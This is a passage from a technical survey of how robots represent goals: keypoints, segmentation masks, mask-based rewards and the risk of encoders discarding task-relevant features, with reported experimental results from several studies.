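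*A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation with VLM-Generated Iterative Keypoint Rewards* (2025) has GPT-4o write a reward function that rises as the chosen points approach their targets. In *EmboAlign* (2026), the model writes constraints as short programs. Each program c returns zero or less when the points k satisfy it, and the total cost is

Σ_c Σ_t max(0, c(k_t))²

If a mug has to stay within 2 centimetres of a spot, c could be its distance from it in centimetres, minus 2. A mug 15 centimetres away adds 13² = 169 at that moment, while a mug 1 centimetre away adds nothing.

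These systems replace the goal photo with an instruction, which avoids the photo's accidental details but relies on the model to interpret the instruction correctly. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns constraints from demonstrations. Assuming that demonstrators take short paths unless something prevents it, the program infers the constraints on distance and angle that would explain each detour. A person still has to supply the final positions. *Correspondence-Oriented Imitation Learning* (Cao, Bhaumik and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the path that chosen points should follow, in as much or as little detail as the task needs.

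*On the Generalization Capabilities, Design Choices and Limitations of Keypoint Imitation Learning* (Lips, Moletta and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest real-robot test of keypoints, with over 2,000 trials. The keypoints are given to a policy as input. A person marks three to six points on one reference image per category, and a pretrained network finds the pixels with the most similar features in each new frame. The table covers five tasks, with 50 trials per cell.

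| Policy input | As in training | New objects | Distractors and new table colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoints | 88% | 68% | 70% |
| Masks and estimated depth | 80% | 74% | 66% |
| Colour images | 74% | 56% | 10% |

Keypoints made the policy much more robust to changes in the scene than colour images did, but no more robust than masks with depth did. Lips and colleagues suggest this may be because current software is better at producing masks and depth maps than at finding keypoints.

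### Hidden points and lookalikes

In one of kPAM's two failures on the shelf task, the robot placed a mug upside down. The mug had been lying on its side with the handle hidden from the camera, and the detector confused the base with the opening. As a result, the wrong placement got a perfect score under the formulas. Manuelli and colleagues suggest having the detector estimate its confidence, so that the robot can take another look when confidence is low.

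Objects with repeated parts cause similar mistakes. *Self-Supervised Keypoint Discovery in Behavioral Videos* (2021) reports that points on a person's left and right sides can swap when the person turns around. A keypoint on one corner of a square block could match any of the four corners. Points on an axis of symmetry avoid the problem, which is one advantage of using the centre of a mug's opening instead of a spot on its rim.

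Keypoints are less reliable at unfamiliar angles, even for objects with distinct parts. When Lips and colleagues let two kinds of object start in any orientation instead of within 30 degrees of a standard one, success fell from 77% to 35% with keypoints, but only from 77% to 70% with masks and depth. A second object of the same kind can also cause errors, because a tracker may jump from one shoe to another as they pass each other.

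Clutter can interfere before the policy or planner receives any points. In *AFFORD2ACT*, Singh, Torshizi and colleagues (2025) reduced each camera image to 19 points, 15 of them on the part of the object involved in the task. The policy succeeded 92% of the time with familiar objects and 78% with clutter and a person moving nearby, the lowest rate in their four tests with changed scenes. The policy received only the points, but the distractors could cause errors in the software that placed and tracked them.

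Keypoints learned without labels also tend to land on whatever is moving. *Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control* (2019) introduced Transporter, which finds points that help to reconstruct one video frame from another, and acknowledges that it can't handle moving backgrounds. In *Unsupervised Object Keypoint Learning using Local Spatial Predictability*, Gopalakrishnan, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) confirmed that Transporter tends to place points on moving regions even when those regions are uninformative. Their method instead looks for places where an image patch is hard to predict from its surroundings, such as the edge of an object. Agents using these points did better in Atari games, including games with moving backgrounds. But points might still land on a video full of varied objects, since it also contains patches that are hard to predict.

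### Cloth, liquids and a full cup

kPAM's solver assumes that the whole object moves rigidly, so it can't plan how to fold a towel. Other keypoint methods can handle soft objects. Keypoint3D learned to wind a simulated scarf around a mannequin's neck, and KUDA's targets can describe a rope. But a few points constrain a soft object only where they are. A towel can have all four corners in the right places and still be crumpled in the middle.

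Liquids have no lasting parts to track. In the pouring task of Lips and colleagues, a trial succeeds if the robot holds the bottle over the cup and tilts it past horizontal, so an empty bottle would also pass. A full cup and an empty one have the same base, opening and handle, so kPAM's formulas give the same result for both. A designer could add a point at the liquid's surface, but the camera would have to see into the cup. Turning on the lamp doesn't change any positions, so that goal needs a separate measurement, such as brightness.

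*VerifLM* (2026) argues that keypoints can also leave too much open when a task requires an exact position, angle or contact. Its method edits the camera image to show the finished arrangement, works out the object's target pose from the edited image, and checks that pose in a physical simulation. For rigid objects, this is mainly a problem when the goal has too few points, because targets for three points that aren't in a line fix the whole pose. But adding points can bring back details that the designer may have wanted to ignore. For example, adding a third point to a mug forces its handle to match the photo, when two points would have let it face any way.

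## With identifiable objects: removing the rest with segmentation masks

A mask marks every visible pixel of a chosen object, so a person only has to name the object, not choose points on it. In tests by Lips and colleagues, masks with depth also worked better than keypoints for unfamiliar orientations.

### From a name to a mask

Pretrained segmentation models can now produce a mask from a word or a click. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used model that finds, outlines and tracks objects. Such a model can be used on the mug scene as follows.

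1. Someone types "mug" or clicks on the mug. A short phrase returns every matching object in the image, while a click selects just one.
2. The model outlines the mug in the current view and in the goal photo. For a typed phrase, it scores each candidate by multiplying two probabilities: that the image contains a mug at all, and that this candidate is a mug if so. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.72.
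3. The model tracks the mug through the video. It carries the mask forward from frame to frame and matches it against new detections. At regular intervals, it replaces the tracked mask with a new detection if the two overlap by at least 80% and the model is confident about both. This helps the tracker recover when something hides the mug or a similar object passes by.
4. The designer decides how the robot will use the masks.

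On a high-end graphics processor, SAM 3 takes about 30 milliseconds for a single image and can track about five objects in nearly real time. Its developer, Meta, released a version in March 2026 that tracks several objects much faster. By default, SAM 3 delays its video output by 15 frames, or half a second at 30 frames per second, to filter out false detections. A robot that has to react to moving objects may need this delay turned off.

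Once both images have a mask for the mug, the simplest comparison is the distance in pixels between the centres of the two masks. Overlap between the masks gives less guidance. If the mug is 10 pixels wide, moving it from 30 to 15 pixels from its target leaves the overlap at zero. Both measures ignore the wallpaper and the book, but they work only if the camera is in the same place for both images.

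### Four uses for a mask

A mask can change what the robot receives as input, what it earns a reward for, or what its encoder learns.

| Use | Effect | When the system needs masks |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the other pixels | The encoder receives only the chosen objects | In training and in use |
| Give the mask as an extra input | The encoder receives the whole image and a map of the chosen objects | In training and in use |
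| Compute the reward from the mask | The reward depends on the mask's size or position | While the robot learns |
| Reconstruct only the masked regions | The encoder has less reason to store the rest | In training only |

Even with perfect masks, a deleted object can still affect the comparison if it was covering something relevant. If a book covers half the mug, deleting the book's pixels doesn't bring back the hidden half, so the mug's mask has the wrong shape and centre.

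### Dynamic Object Masks

*Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published in the Reinforcement Learning Journal, 2026) uses masks as both an input and a reward. In its main task, a robot arm with a camera near its gripper must reach one of several objects.

1. At every step, a detector draws a box around the target in the current view. The mask is 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere.
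2. The program adds the mask to the red, green and blue channels of the image as a fourth channel. It stacks the three latest frames, so the policy receives 12 channels of 90 × 160 pixels.
3. The policy also receives the positions of the arm's joints and its own last action. It then chooses how fast to move each joint.
4. The program computes a reward from F, the fraction of the view that the mask covers:

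r = 2 / (1 + e^(−10F)) − 1

The reward is about 0.05 when the mask covers 1% of the view, 0.46 when it covers 10%, and 0.99 when it covers half, so it rises fastest while the target still looks small. The robot also loses one point per step, which encourages it to hurry, and gets a bonus when it arrives.

This reward doesn't require the target's 3D position, but the camera has to move with the robot. With a fixed camera, the mug's mask wouldn't grow as the gripper approached.

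The team tested the mask input with two simulated arms and 20 everyday objects, five of which the agents never saw in training. For this comparison, the reward came from the true distance to the target. Agents with masks got within 10 centimetres of the target in 99.9% of trials, for both familiar and new objects. Agents that received the target's exact 3D position did so in about 99%. Agents that received a code number for the object, an embedding of its name or a close-up photo of it learned poorly.

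In a separate test, the mask-size reward worked about as well as the distance reward and made training steadier. A wheeled robot that had to drive to coloured stickers did slightly worse with masks than with exact positions, because the mask is blank when the target is out of view and the robot has to turn around to find it.

For the task of picking up objects, the team gave the mask-size reward only when the target's mask was between the gripper's fingers. Nine of the eleven agents trained this way succeeded in more than 90% of trials, compared with two of the eleven that received the target's 3D position and a distance reward. The unsuccessful agents with the distance reward hovered near the object without grasping it, because that reward gave them no incentive to line up their fingers. The gap is therefore probably due in large part to the reward, and not only to using a mask to describe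 the goal.

### Real arms and detector errors

Shahriar and colleagues then moved a policy trained in simulation to a real arm, where a text-based detector called Grounding DINO supplied the boxes. The gripper got within 15 centimetres of the target, a looser threshold than the one in simulation, in 96% of trials with familiar objects and in 92% with each of two sets of new objects. Each percentage comes from 25 trials, so the difference is one trial.

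A second real arm learned from scratch with four objects on a table. It learned to reach them within 60,000 steps when a detector called Detic supplied the masks. It failed with another detector, Grounding DINO, which often drew boxes around the wrong things. Because the agent was still learning, it pursued the rewards that these false masks produced. The same errors might have spoiled only a few attempts by a policy that had finished training.

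*Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (Wang, Bellinger and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, measured how detector errors affect grasping in simulation. A trial counted as a success if one side of the gripper touched the target. A policy trained on exact masks but tested with masks from Grounding DINO succeeded in 82% of trials when a new object was alone on the table, 79% with one other object and 67% with two. On familiar objects, success was 90% after training on exact masks, but only 21% when the policy was trained on the detector's masks instead of exact ones.

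The study also compared masks with pictures as goals. A policy given a picture of the target object succeeded with 62% of familiar objects and 28% of new ones, while one given exact masks succeeded with 89% and 90%. But each picture was a generic image of the object by itself, not a photo of a finished scene, so the result doesn't show that masks are better for describing an arrangement.

### Which object, and where it should go

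A goal photo shows where the mug should end up, which way its handle should point and how far it should be from the book. A box around the mug in the current view identifies only the object to reach.

To specify an arrangement, a designer therefore needs another mask for the destination. Segmenting the mug in the goal photo provides this mask, which gives the target position, and the mask's outline gives some information about orientation.

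Experiments by Chatterjee and colleagues with edited goal images suggest that it matters how accurately a goal image shows where objects should end up. Their editor used masks to control which regions of the picture it changed. Adding a mask of the objects' final positions raised the success rate on single tasks from 60.1% to 73.1% with one policy and from 13.8% to 29.2% with another. The policies received only the edited images, so the masks helped by making those images more accurate.

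### Deleting pixels or marking them

Masking out everything except the mug and its destination removes the wallpaper, but it also removes a box blocking the robot's path. The robot needs to see the box to move around it, even though the box doesn't affect whether the task is done. A designer can therefore apply the mask only when comparing the scene with the goal photo, and give the policy the full image.

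*RoboMP-DINOv2* (Qi and Yang, 2026) goes further and argues that masks should guide the encoder without removing anything. Its encoder works in four steps.

1. DINOv2 turns the image into an 8 × 8 grid of feature vectors.
2. For each mask, the program adds a learned vector to the grid cells that the mask covers. If F is the feature vector of a cell and P encodes the cell's position, the result is

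S = F + P + Σᵣ Mᵣ eᵣ

where Mᵣ is 1 if mask r covers the cell and 0 otherwise, and eᵣ is the learned vector for that mask.

3. A transformer lets marked and unmarked cells influence one another, so the result can represent an obstacle between a can and its target.
4. The program averages all the cells and passes the result to the policy.

If a mask is wrong, the extra vector ends up in the wrong place, but the image features are still there.

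Qi and Yang compared this encoder with four others on seven simulated tasks. Every policy learned to imitate 100 demonstrations per task, recorded in uncluttered scenes, and received a written instruction instead of a goal image. The masks were exact in training but came from Grounding DINO and the original SAM in the tests. The first two columns of results are averages over all seven tasks, and the other two each show a single task with added clutter.

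| Use of the masks | New positions | Added clutter | Placing a cube | Moving a can past an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete other pixels | 8.1% | 6.3% | 31% | 0% |
| Delete other points from a 3D scan | 28.6% | 16.4% | 78% | 3% |
| No masks | 50.7% | 41.0% | 34% | 52% |
| Masks as extra image channels | 55.9% | 36.8% | 64% | 3% |
| RoboMP-DINOv2 | 60.7% | 59.7% | 56% | 80% |

Deleting the rest of the scene from the 3D scan did best on the cube task, where the cube and its target were nearly all that mattered, but it almost always failed when there was an obstacle to avoid. Extra channels weren't a safe alternative, because clutter cut their success rate on the obstacle task from 77% to 3%.

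These results don't show that deletion alone caused the low averages, because the methods also used different networks, and a policy that receives only masked pixels probably loses the most performance when the masks become less accurate at test time. Qi and Yang treat the figures as comparisons of whole systems. In a more controlled test on three tasks, they kept the rest of the encoder and either removed the added vectors or marked the entire image. Both versions did worse than the original on every task.

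Masks can also restrict colour changes in training images to particular objects. Qi and Yang repainted only the masked objects in each training image to teach a policy to ignore their colour. They tested this in a kitchen task where a green light on the stove meant the robot should remove a pot and a red light meant it should put butter in. The policy succeeded 88% of the time with the green light and 71% with the red one. A standard DINOv2 policy trained with colour changes to the whole image succeeded 25% and 19% of the time, probably because those changes had taught it to ignore the light.

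### Reconstructing only what the mask covers

A mask can also keep an autoencoder from storing the wallpaper. If the autoencoder is trained to output an image that is black everywhere outside the mug, it only needs to store information about the mug.

*Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to DreamerV3. Its method, Segmentation Dreamer, gives the encoder the complete image but trains the decoder to reconstruct only the parts the mask keeps. The trained agent therefore runs without a segmentation model.

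The masks came from a segmentation model adapted with one to ten labelled images. Such a model often misses part of an object. If the mug covers 100 pixels and the model misses 20 of them in one frame, those 20 pixels are black in the target, and training penalises the decoder for correctly drawing the mug there.

To avoid this, a second decoder predicts the mask. It tends to be less affected by brief gaps because the world model also carries information from earlier frames. When the segmentation model leaves out a pixel that the second decoder confidently includes, the program ignores the reconstruction error at that pixel.

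The team tested this on six simulated control tasks with driving videos in the background, using a segmentation model given one labelled image per task. The agents learned from rewards, without goal images. Segmentation Dreamer scored 674 on average, compared with 563 without the rule for ignoring doubtful pixels and 578 when the encoder also received masked images. The last result is further evidence against deleting pixels from the input, although deletion did slightly better on one task with small objects.

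With exact masks, the method did about as well on most tasks as DreamerV3 did without distractors. The main exception was the running cheetah task. The mask included only the cheetah's body, but the cheetah's movement also depends on contact with the ground. Adding the ground to the mask made learning faster and brought the score closer to DreamerV3's.

For the mug scene, a designer could leave the book out of the reconstruction target even though the robot can move it, which training on recorded actions alone can't achieve. But this choice is built into the encoder, so the designer would have to retrain it for a task about the book, whereas an input mask can change from one task to the next. These experiments also don't show that the resulting latent distance works with a goal photo.

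### A slightly wrong mask and a mask of the wrong mug

Suppose the mug appears as a 10 × 10 pixel square. One mask misses the mug's two right-hand columns (20 pixels). Another mask perfectly outlines an identical mug 30 pixels away. The table compares the two masks, using a 90 × 160 pixel image for the mask-size reward.

| | Mask misses 20 pixels | Mask selects the other mug |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of the right mug | 80 | 0 |
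| Overlap with the correct mask, as a share of their combined area | 80 / 100 = 0.8 | 0 / 200 = 0 |
| Error in the mask's centre | 1 pixel | 30 pixels |
| Mask-size reward (0.035 with the correct mask) | 0.028 | 0.035 |

The incomplete mask barely affects the comparison with a goal photo. If the mask in the goal photo misses the same two columns, even the one-pixel error cancels out. The mask of the other mug has the right size, shape and colour, so the robot gets the full reward even though the mask leads it to the wrong place. A check for clean outlines would score this mask higher than the incomplete one.

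Missing pixels can still matter if the task depends on them. If the 20 missing pixels show the mug's handle, and the handle has to face the wall, the incomplete mask removes the detail the robot has to check.

Training can tolerate quite rough outlines, as Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Segment to Focus*. Their method, MaskLAM, learns from videos without recorded actions. One network infers a short code for what the agent did between two frames, and another uses the code to predict the next frame. Only errors inside the agent's mask count:

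L = ‖M ⊙ (ô − o)‖² / |M|

Here o is the real next frame, ô is the prediction, M is the mask, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and |M| is the number of pixels in the mask. The error only counts pixels inside the mask, so the code doesn't need to account for a moving background.

On simulated robot-arm videos with moving backgrounds, the team measured how accurately a simple readout could recover the true actions from the codes. The error was 0.088 with exact masks, 0.090 with masks from SAM 2.1, and 0.309 when the model had to predict the whole frame. When they shrank or expanded the exact masks by up to three pixels, overlap with the originals fell to as little as 0.4, but the error stayed below that of all three rival methods that learned without action labels.

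This tolerance applies to errors at a mask's edges. Shrinking or expanding a mask keeps it on the same object, but Fechner and colleagues list ambiguous prompts and masks that drift between objects among the known failures of segmentation models. The masks here also affected only training, where errors can average out over many frames, but a robot that selects the wrong mug at the start of an attempt may use that mask until the end.

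### Picking the right one of several similar objects

Given the phrase "red can", SAM 3 returns every red can on the table. A longer phrase may not help, because SAM 3 handles only short descriptions. *Towards Fine-Grained Object Manipulation* (Meng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAM 3 confused similar objects even when the prompt named the colour, brand and type.

Their solution is to register each object in advance. Someone takes up to 60 phone pictures of the can against a plain background, and a program pastes it into artificial scenes with other objects. In about 15 minutes, the program learns a replacement for the text prompt that selects this can and rejects the others, without changing SAM 3. On test images of 30 objects, the learned replacements worked better than the original prompts and three other ways of adapting SAM 3. During a task, the program finds the can again whenever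 the tracker's confidence drops too low.

Similar objects may be less of a problem once the mask covers the right one. *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys* (2025) describes a policy that focuses on the part of the image under the target's mask. In simulation, it grasped the target 80% of the time when the target was alone on the table, 71% with a random extra object and 74% with a second copy of the target.

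A vision-language model can select the objects when a task needs several in turn. *RAIN* (Lee, Shim and colleagues, 2026) combines such a model with SAM 3.

1. Qwen3.5, the vision-language model, divides the task into steps, each with an action and a target, such as "grasp" and the can of soup.
2. SAM 3 proposes masks for each target.
3. Qwen3.5 picks the mask that fits best, and SAM 3 tracks it.
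4. A policy receives the type of action and the mask, and moves the robot.
5. When a further network judges that the step is complete, the system moves to the next one.

A placing step can have its own mask, such as one covering the plate that the can of soup should go on. This marks the destination region without a goal photo, but doesn't specify where on the plate the can should stand or which way it should face.

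The team tested RAIN on 60 simulated tasks that required it to use familiar skills in new ways. It succeeded 60.7% of the time with exact masks and 53.9% with masks from Qwen3.5 and SAM 3, so mask errors lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points. Using a version of Qwen3.5 more than twice as large didn't help. The best rival system, which used no masks, reached 35.3%. RAIN's lead also depended on training with artificial movements towards alternative targets. Without this training, it reached only 32.6%, even with exact masks.

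Mask errors did the most harm in long tasks. On a set of familiar multi-stage tasks, success fell from 93.6% with exact masks to 82.4% with predicted ones. If the tracker has a 95% chance of staying on the right object in each step, and errors are independent, it gets through five steps without a mistake only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time.

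## Checking that nothing important was discarded

A mask that outlines the mug perfectly is still wrong if the person also cared about the book. Suppose she wanted the mug at 40 centimetres and the book at 10, as in her photograph. In outcome A, the mug is in place but the book is at 30. The weights that worked for the original mug scene, (1, 0, 0), give this outcome a distance of 0, even though the book is 20 centimetres off. With the weights she now needs, (1, 1, 0), the distance is 400.

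Over-invariance means ignoring a feature that the task depends on, and it is harder to notice than distraction. A distracted robot is usually easy to spot because it keeps retrying or its distance to the goal never gets low. With an over-invariant comparison, the distance falls to zero and the robot stops and logs a success, even if the ignored feature is wrong. Tests with distractors don't reveal the problem, since an encoder that ignores everything passes all of them. Detecting it requires measuring the feature separately, such as the position of a book the robot was supposed to move.

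### A visible patch that prediction misses

Pendharkar tested whether an encoder can drop a feature that is plainly visible and decides the reward. The images are the same as in the earlier experiment, with a two-valued corner patch over a background pattern that moves in a fixed, predictable way. The agent earns 1 point if its action matches the patch and nothing otherwise. In the main test, the patch takes a random value at every step, whatever the agent does.

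The design separately varies whether the agent controls the patch, whether the reward depends on it, and how likely the patch is to keep its value from one step to the next. The last setting changes how predictable the patch is without changing how much it matters.

Six encoders with the same architecture learned from 20,000 steps of random actions. A linear classifier then predicted the patch from each frozen embedding; chance accuracy is 50%. The table gives averages over three runs in the main environment and in a second one that looks like a grid world.

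| What the encoder learned to predict | Patch read correctly | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself (reconstruction) | 100% | 100% |
| The next embedding | 51% | 51% |
| The next embedding, given the action | 52% | 61% |
| The next embedding and the action, first variant | 52% | 52% |
| The next embedding and the action, second variant | 52% | 60% |
| The next embedding and the reward | 100% | 100% |

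A simplified example shows why prediction discourages recording the patch. Suppose one number in the embedding is −1 or +1 depending on the patch. If the next value is equally likely to be either, the best prediction is 0, and the squared error is 1 at every step. An encoder that leaves out the patch avoids this error and can still satisfy the rule against collapse, because the moving background provides plenty of variation.

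The embeddings had not collapsed, and in the main environment their variation was spread over about 40 directions. Enlarging the embedding from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised accuracy only from 51% to 56%. Predictability made a large difference. In a third environment, the classifier read the patch correctly 61% of the time when the patch changed at random and 100% when it kept its value.

Unpredictability is only part of the explanation. In another condition, the agent's actions set the patch's next value, and the reward still depended on the patch. The encoder that received the action had enough information to predict the patch, but the classifier still scored only 51%. Pendharkar's introduction describes this as a trivial case in which every method keeps the feature. The patch may be too small to add much to the prediction error, like the small objects that LeWorldModel left out in Strohm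 and colleagues' pushing task.

Also predicting rewards fixed this and required few labels. The classifier classified the patch correctly 72% of the time when 1% of the steps had reward labels, 77% with 2%, and 100% with 5%. This encoder kept information about the patch only when the reward depended on it, whereas reconstruction kept it in every condition. The labels have to include some successes because, as with bisimulation, a reward that is always zero can't separate any states.

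The images are tiny and artificial, and Pendharkar didn't test large pretrained networks or goal images. The experiment shows that this kind of loss can happen, but it doesn't measure how often.

### Which objectives are provably sufficient

Rakelly and colleagues checked which training objectives based on mutual information guarantee a sufficient embedding. Mutual information, I(X; Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Zₜ is the embedding and Aₜ is the action at step t.

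- Forward information, I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ), links the current embedding and action to the next embedding. As noted earlier, maximising it is sufficient for every reward function.
- State-only information, I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ), leaves out the action. Maximising it is not always sufficient.
- Inverse information, I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ), corresponds to inverse dynamics over k steps. Maximising it is not always sufficient either.

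The proof for forward information relies on the reward being a function of the state. If the embedding and action predict future states as well as possible, they also predict future rewards as well as possible, and therefore the value of each action.

State-only information can miss differences that matter for choosing an action. For example, in one room the left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the garage, while in another the doors are swapped. A robot that picks doors at random reaches the kitchen half the time from either room, so telling the rooms apart doesn't help predict where it goes next. An encoder can therefore merge the rooms without losing any state-only information, but a robot sent to the kitchen then can't tell which door to take. Rakelly and colleagues worked out an example with this structure, in which a policy using the merged embedding earned half the best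 possible return.

An encoder trained on inverse information can merge states that the policy needs to tell apart. Suppose two states each offer the actions left and right, and the four moves lead to four different places. The place reached always reveals the action, so the encoder can merge the two starting states. If the reward lies to the left from one state and to the right from the other, the policy can't tell which way to go. Training the encoder to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't help if both starting states give the same reward.

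The team saw both failures in a simple video game where a paddle has to catch falling fruit. They trained the encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, then froze them while an agent learned to play. With inverse information, the embedding recorded the fruit's position poorly because the player doesn't control the fruit, and the agent learned more slowly and scored lower. In a second version, the paddle was a gripper that had to be open to catch anything. A single action sets the gripper, so its current state doesn't help predict its later state. With state-only information, the gripper's state could be read from the embedding about as accurately as by chance. Forward information worked in both versions, and the gaps grew when the team added random coloured circles to the background.

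In Pendharkar's experiment, an encoder trained to predict the next embedding from the current one and the action lost the patch. The reward there depended on whether the action matched the patch, a case the theorem doesn't cover, so the result doesn't contradict it. If the next image had shown whether they matched, the patch would have helped to predict it. Goal photographs fit the theorem better, because success depends on the final scene. But the guarantee requires perfect training on data that covers every state, and it doesn't extend to how much each feature counts in the latent distance.

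### What altered copies and matched pairs erase

Many general-purpose encoders learn from augmentations, which are artificial changes to an image such as cropping, mirroring or recolouring. Training moves the embeddings of altered copies of the same picture closer together, so the encoder may discard information about whatever the alterations change.

| Alteration | What the two copies can disagree about | Possible error with a goal photo |
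|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | Which way a mug's handle points | A mug facing the wrong way counts as finished |
| Changing colours | Whether a light is red or green | A red light matches a green one |
| Cropping | Whether a small object is in view | A missing spoon makes no difference |

*A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning* (Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen, 2024) explains this loss mathematically. It assumes that related images share content, such as the kind of object, and differ in style, such as the object's position or orientation. Fitting this model properly includes a reconstruction term, and reconstructing each image requires its style. Popular training methods approximate the fit without this term, so the embeddings of related images can move closer together until they are identical.

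To see what was missing, the team trained decoders to redraw images from the embeddings. With two popular methods, SimCLR and VICReg, the redrawn digits and clothes lost details such as their orientation. The team's method, which keeps the reconstruction term, did better on tasks that depend on style. It also narrowed, but didn't close, the gap to the popular methods at recognising content in complex images. All the tests used image benchmarks, without robots or actions.

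There is less evidence from control. The gripper result is one direct measurement, because Rakelly and colleagues trained that encoder contrastively on pairs of earlier and later frames. In Qi and Yang's stove experiment, a policy trained on recoloured images did badly when it had to act on the colour of a light. This evidence is less direct because the experiment measured the policy's success rather than what the embedding had lost.

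Dupuis and colleagues explain why common practices in image recognition are poorly suited to control. A classifier can do well without knowing an object's exact position, because position rarely changes what kind of object it is. But a robot may need to act differently when the object moves slightly.

### When a learned distance is too coarse

Pixel distance can beat a learned distance when small movements matter. *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (Ko, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports this result in one simulated task. The robot generates short videos of how a task might go and carries one out. If that plan fails, the robot generates new videos and picks the one least similar to the plans that have already failed. The distance compares generated videos with each other, not a scene with a goal image.

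In one task, the robot has to push a brick up a slope to the right height, so that it slides back down and stops on a grey band. The right height depends on friction, which the robot can't see. In another, it has to find out whether a box lid lifts or slides. The team added random backgrounds and counted how many new plans the robot needed before it succeeded.

| Distance used to reject plans | Brick | Box |
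|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 1.91 |
| DINO features | 5.56 | 1.65 |
| Pixels | 4.89 | 1.79 |
| DINO features, background masked out | 5.54 | 1.65 |
| Pixels, background masked out | 4.53 | 1.65 |

DINO features did better than pixel distance on the box task, where the two kinds of motion look very different, but worse on the brick task. Ko and colleagues suggest that DINO features may discard the fine spatial detail that the brick task requires. Masking out the background helped pixel distance on both tasks but made almost no difference to DINO. This fits their explanation, because a mask can remove distractors but can't restore detail that the encoder has discarded.

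The evidence is weak, however. The comparison has no error bars. In the main test of the brick task, an average over 400 trials had a standard error of about 0.26. If the comparison were equally precise, the gap between DINO and pixels would be less than two standard errors. In a separate test across five tasks, the choice of distance mattered little.

Hu and colleagues also found signs that DINO-WM's features lose geometric detail. They trained probes, small models that predict a known quantity from a frozen embedding, and scored them by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. In Push-T, a linear probe on DINO-WM's features scored 0.93 and 0.97 for the block's two position coordinates, but only 0.59 for the sine of its angle, compared with 0.87 for LeWorldModel. The team compressed DINO-WM's features to about 1,500 numbers before probing them, which may account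 for part of the loss.

### Testing one relevant feature at a time

Before trusting a latent distance, a designer can run the distractor test in reverse and change something that should matter.

1. **Change the feature and watch the distance.** The change should be the smallest one that turns a success into a failure, with everything else fixed. In the mug scene with weights (1, 0, 0), moving the book from 10 to 30 leaves the distance at 0, which exposes the error. Position and orientation need separate tests. In the Push-T scenes of Bhosikar and colleagues, copying only the block's position from one scene to another reproduced 90% of the squared distance between them, and copying only its angle reproduced 61%. LeWorldModel therefore responds to both.
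2. **Train a probe for the feature.** If the distance barely moves, a probe helps to show whether the encoder lost the feature or recorded it too faintly. A lost feature requires new training or a different encoder, while a faint one may only need more weight.
3. **Measure how much the feature counts.** A good probe score doesn't settle this, because a probe can amplify a faint signal and the latent distance can't.

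An average probe score can hide a lost feature. On a task with a cube, LeWorldModel's average R² was 0.81, and its scores for the cube's position were about 0.99. But one of the two numbers that describe the gripper's rotation scored −0.26, worse than guessing the average. A weak probe can also produce a low score. In the same tests, a small neural network usually scored lower than a linear probe, apparently because its training was limited. So it makes sense to try more than one kind of probe before concluding that the information is gone.

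Even a perfect probe score doesn't show that a feature affects the distance, because a probe can amplify a faint signal. In the mug scene, suppose an encoder records the mug's position at a tenth of its real scale, so 40 centimetres becomes 4. A probe can multiply by 10 and recover the position exactly. Yet a mug that is 15 centimetres off adds only 1.5² = 2.25 to the squared distance, while the lamp adds 25. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that a simple formula can recover the task state perfectly from an embedding whose distances have almost no correlation with differences in that state.

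A similar gap appears in practice between what probes can read from an embedding and what its distances reflect. In Push-T, probes read LeWorldModel's embedding with an average R² of 0.92, but the rank correlation between latent distances and true differences was only 0.13. Bhosikar and colleagues reproduced this low correlation and traced it mostly to distant pairs, for which the latent distance has levelled off. The correlation was 0.41 among the closest 5% of pairs and 0.57 among the closest 0.1%. A single correlation over all pairs can therefore make a comparison look worse than it is near the goal, so near and far pairs should be scored separately.

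Hu and colleagues tested whether being able to read a feature from the embedding is enough for planning. They compared SCALE, their method for making latent distances follow true distances, with a version of LeWorldModel trained to predict the true task state from its embedding. The table shows planning success averaged over several search budgets.

| | LeWorldModel | Trained to predict the state | SCALE |
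|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, correlation | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| TwoRoom, success | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| Push-T, correlation | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Push-T, success | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |

In TwoRoom, only the change to the distances helped. In Push-T, predicting the state helped just as much as that change, although it hardly affected the correlation. A high correlation also isn't sufficient for success, since DINO-WM had a correlation of 0.70 in Push-T but succeeded only 51.7% of the time. A planner needs good predictions as well as a good distance, and DINO-WM's predictions of future embeddings were much less accurate in Push-T.

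### Weighting features late

If features stay separate until the comparison, a designer can correct over-invariance by changing a weight. With slots or keypoints, a designer who discovers that the book matters can change its weight from 0 to 1 without retraining the encoder. This works only if the encoder represents the book separately from the mug. Changing a weight can't recover details the encoder never captured, such as the button positions in the image puzzles where the dual goal representation scored zero.

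Hu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *SWIM*, learn the weights from recordings instead of asking a person. Their method requires the true state during training, as a list of separate features q, and gives each feature k a weight gₖ between 0 and 1. The squared distance between states i and j is

D² = Σₖ gₖ (qᵢₖ − qⱼₖ)²

A network learns to predict each recorded action from the current state and the changes that followed, with each change multiplied by its feature's weight. A penalty pushes the weights towards zero, so only those useful for the prediction stay high.

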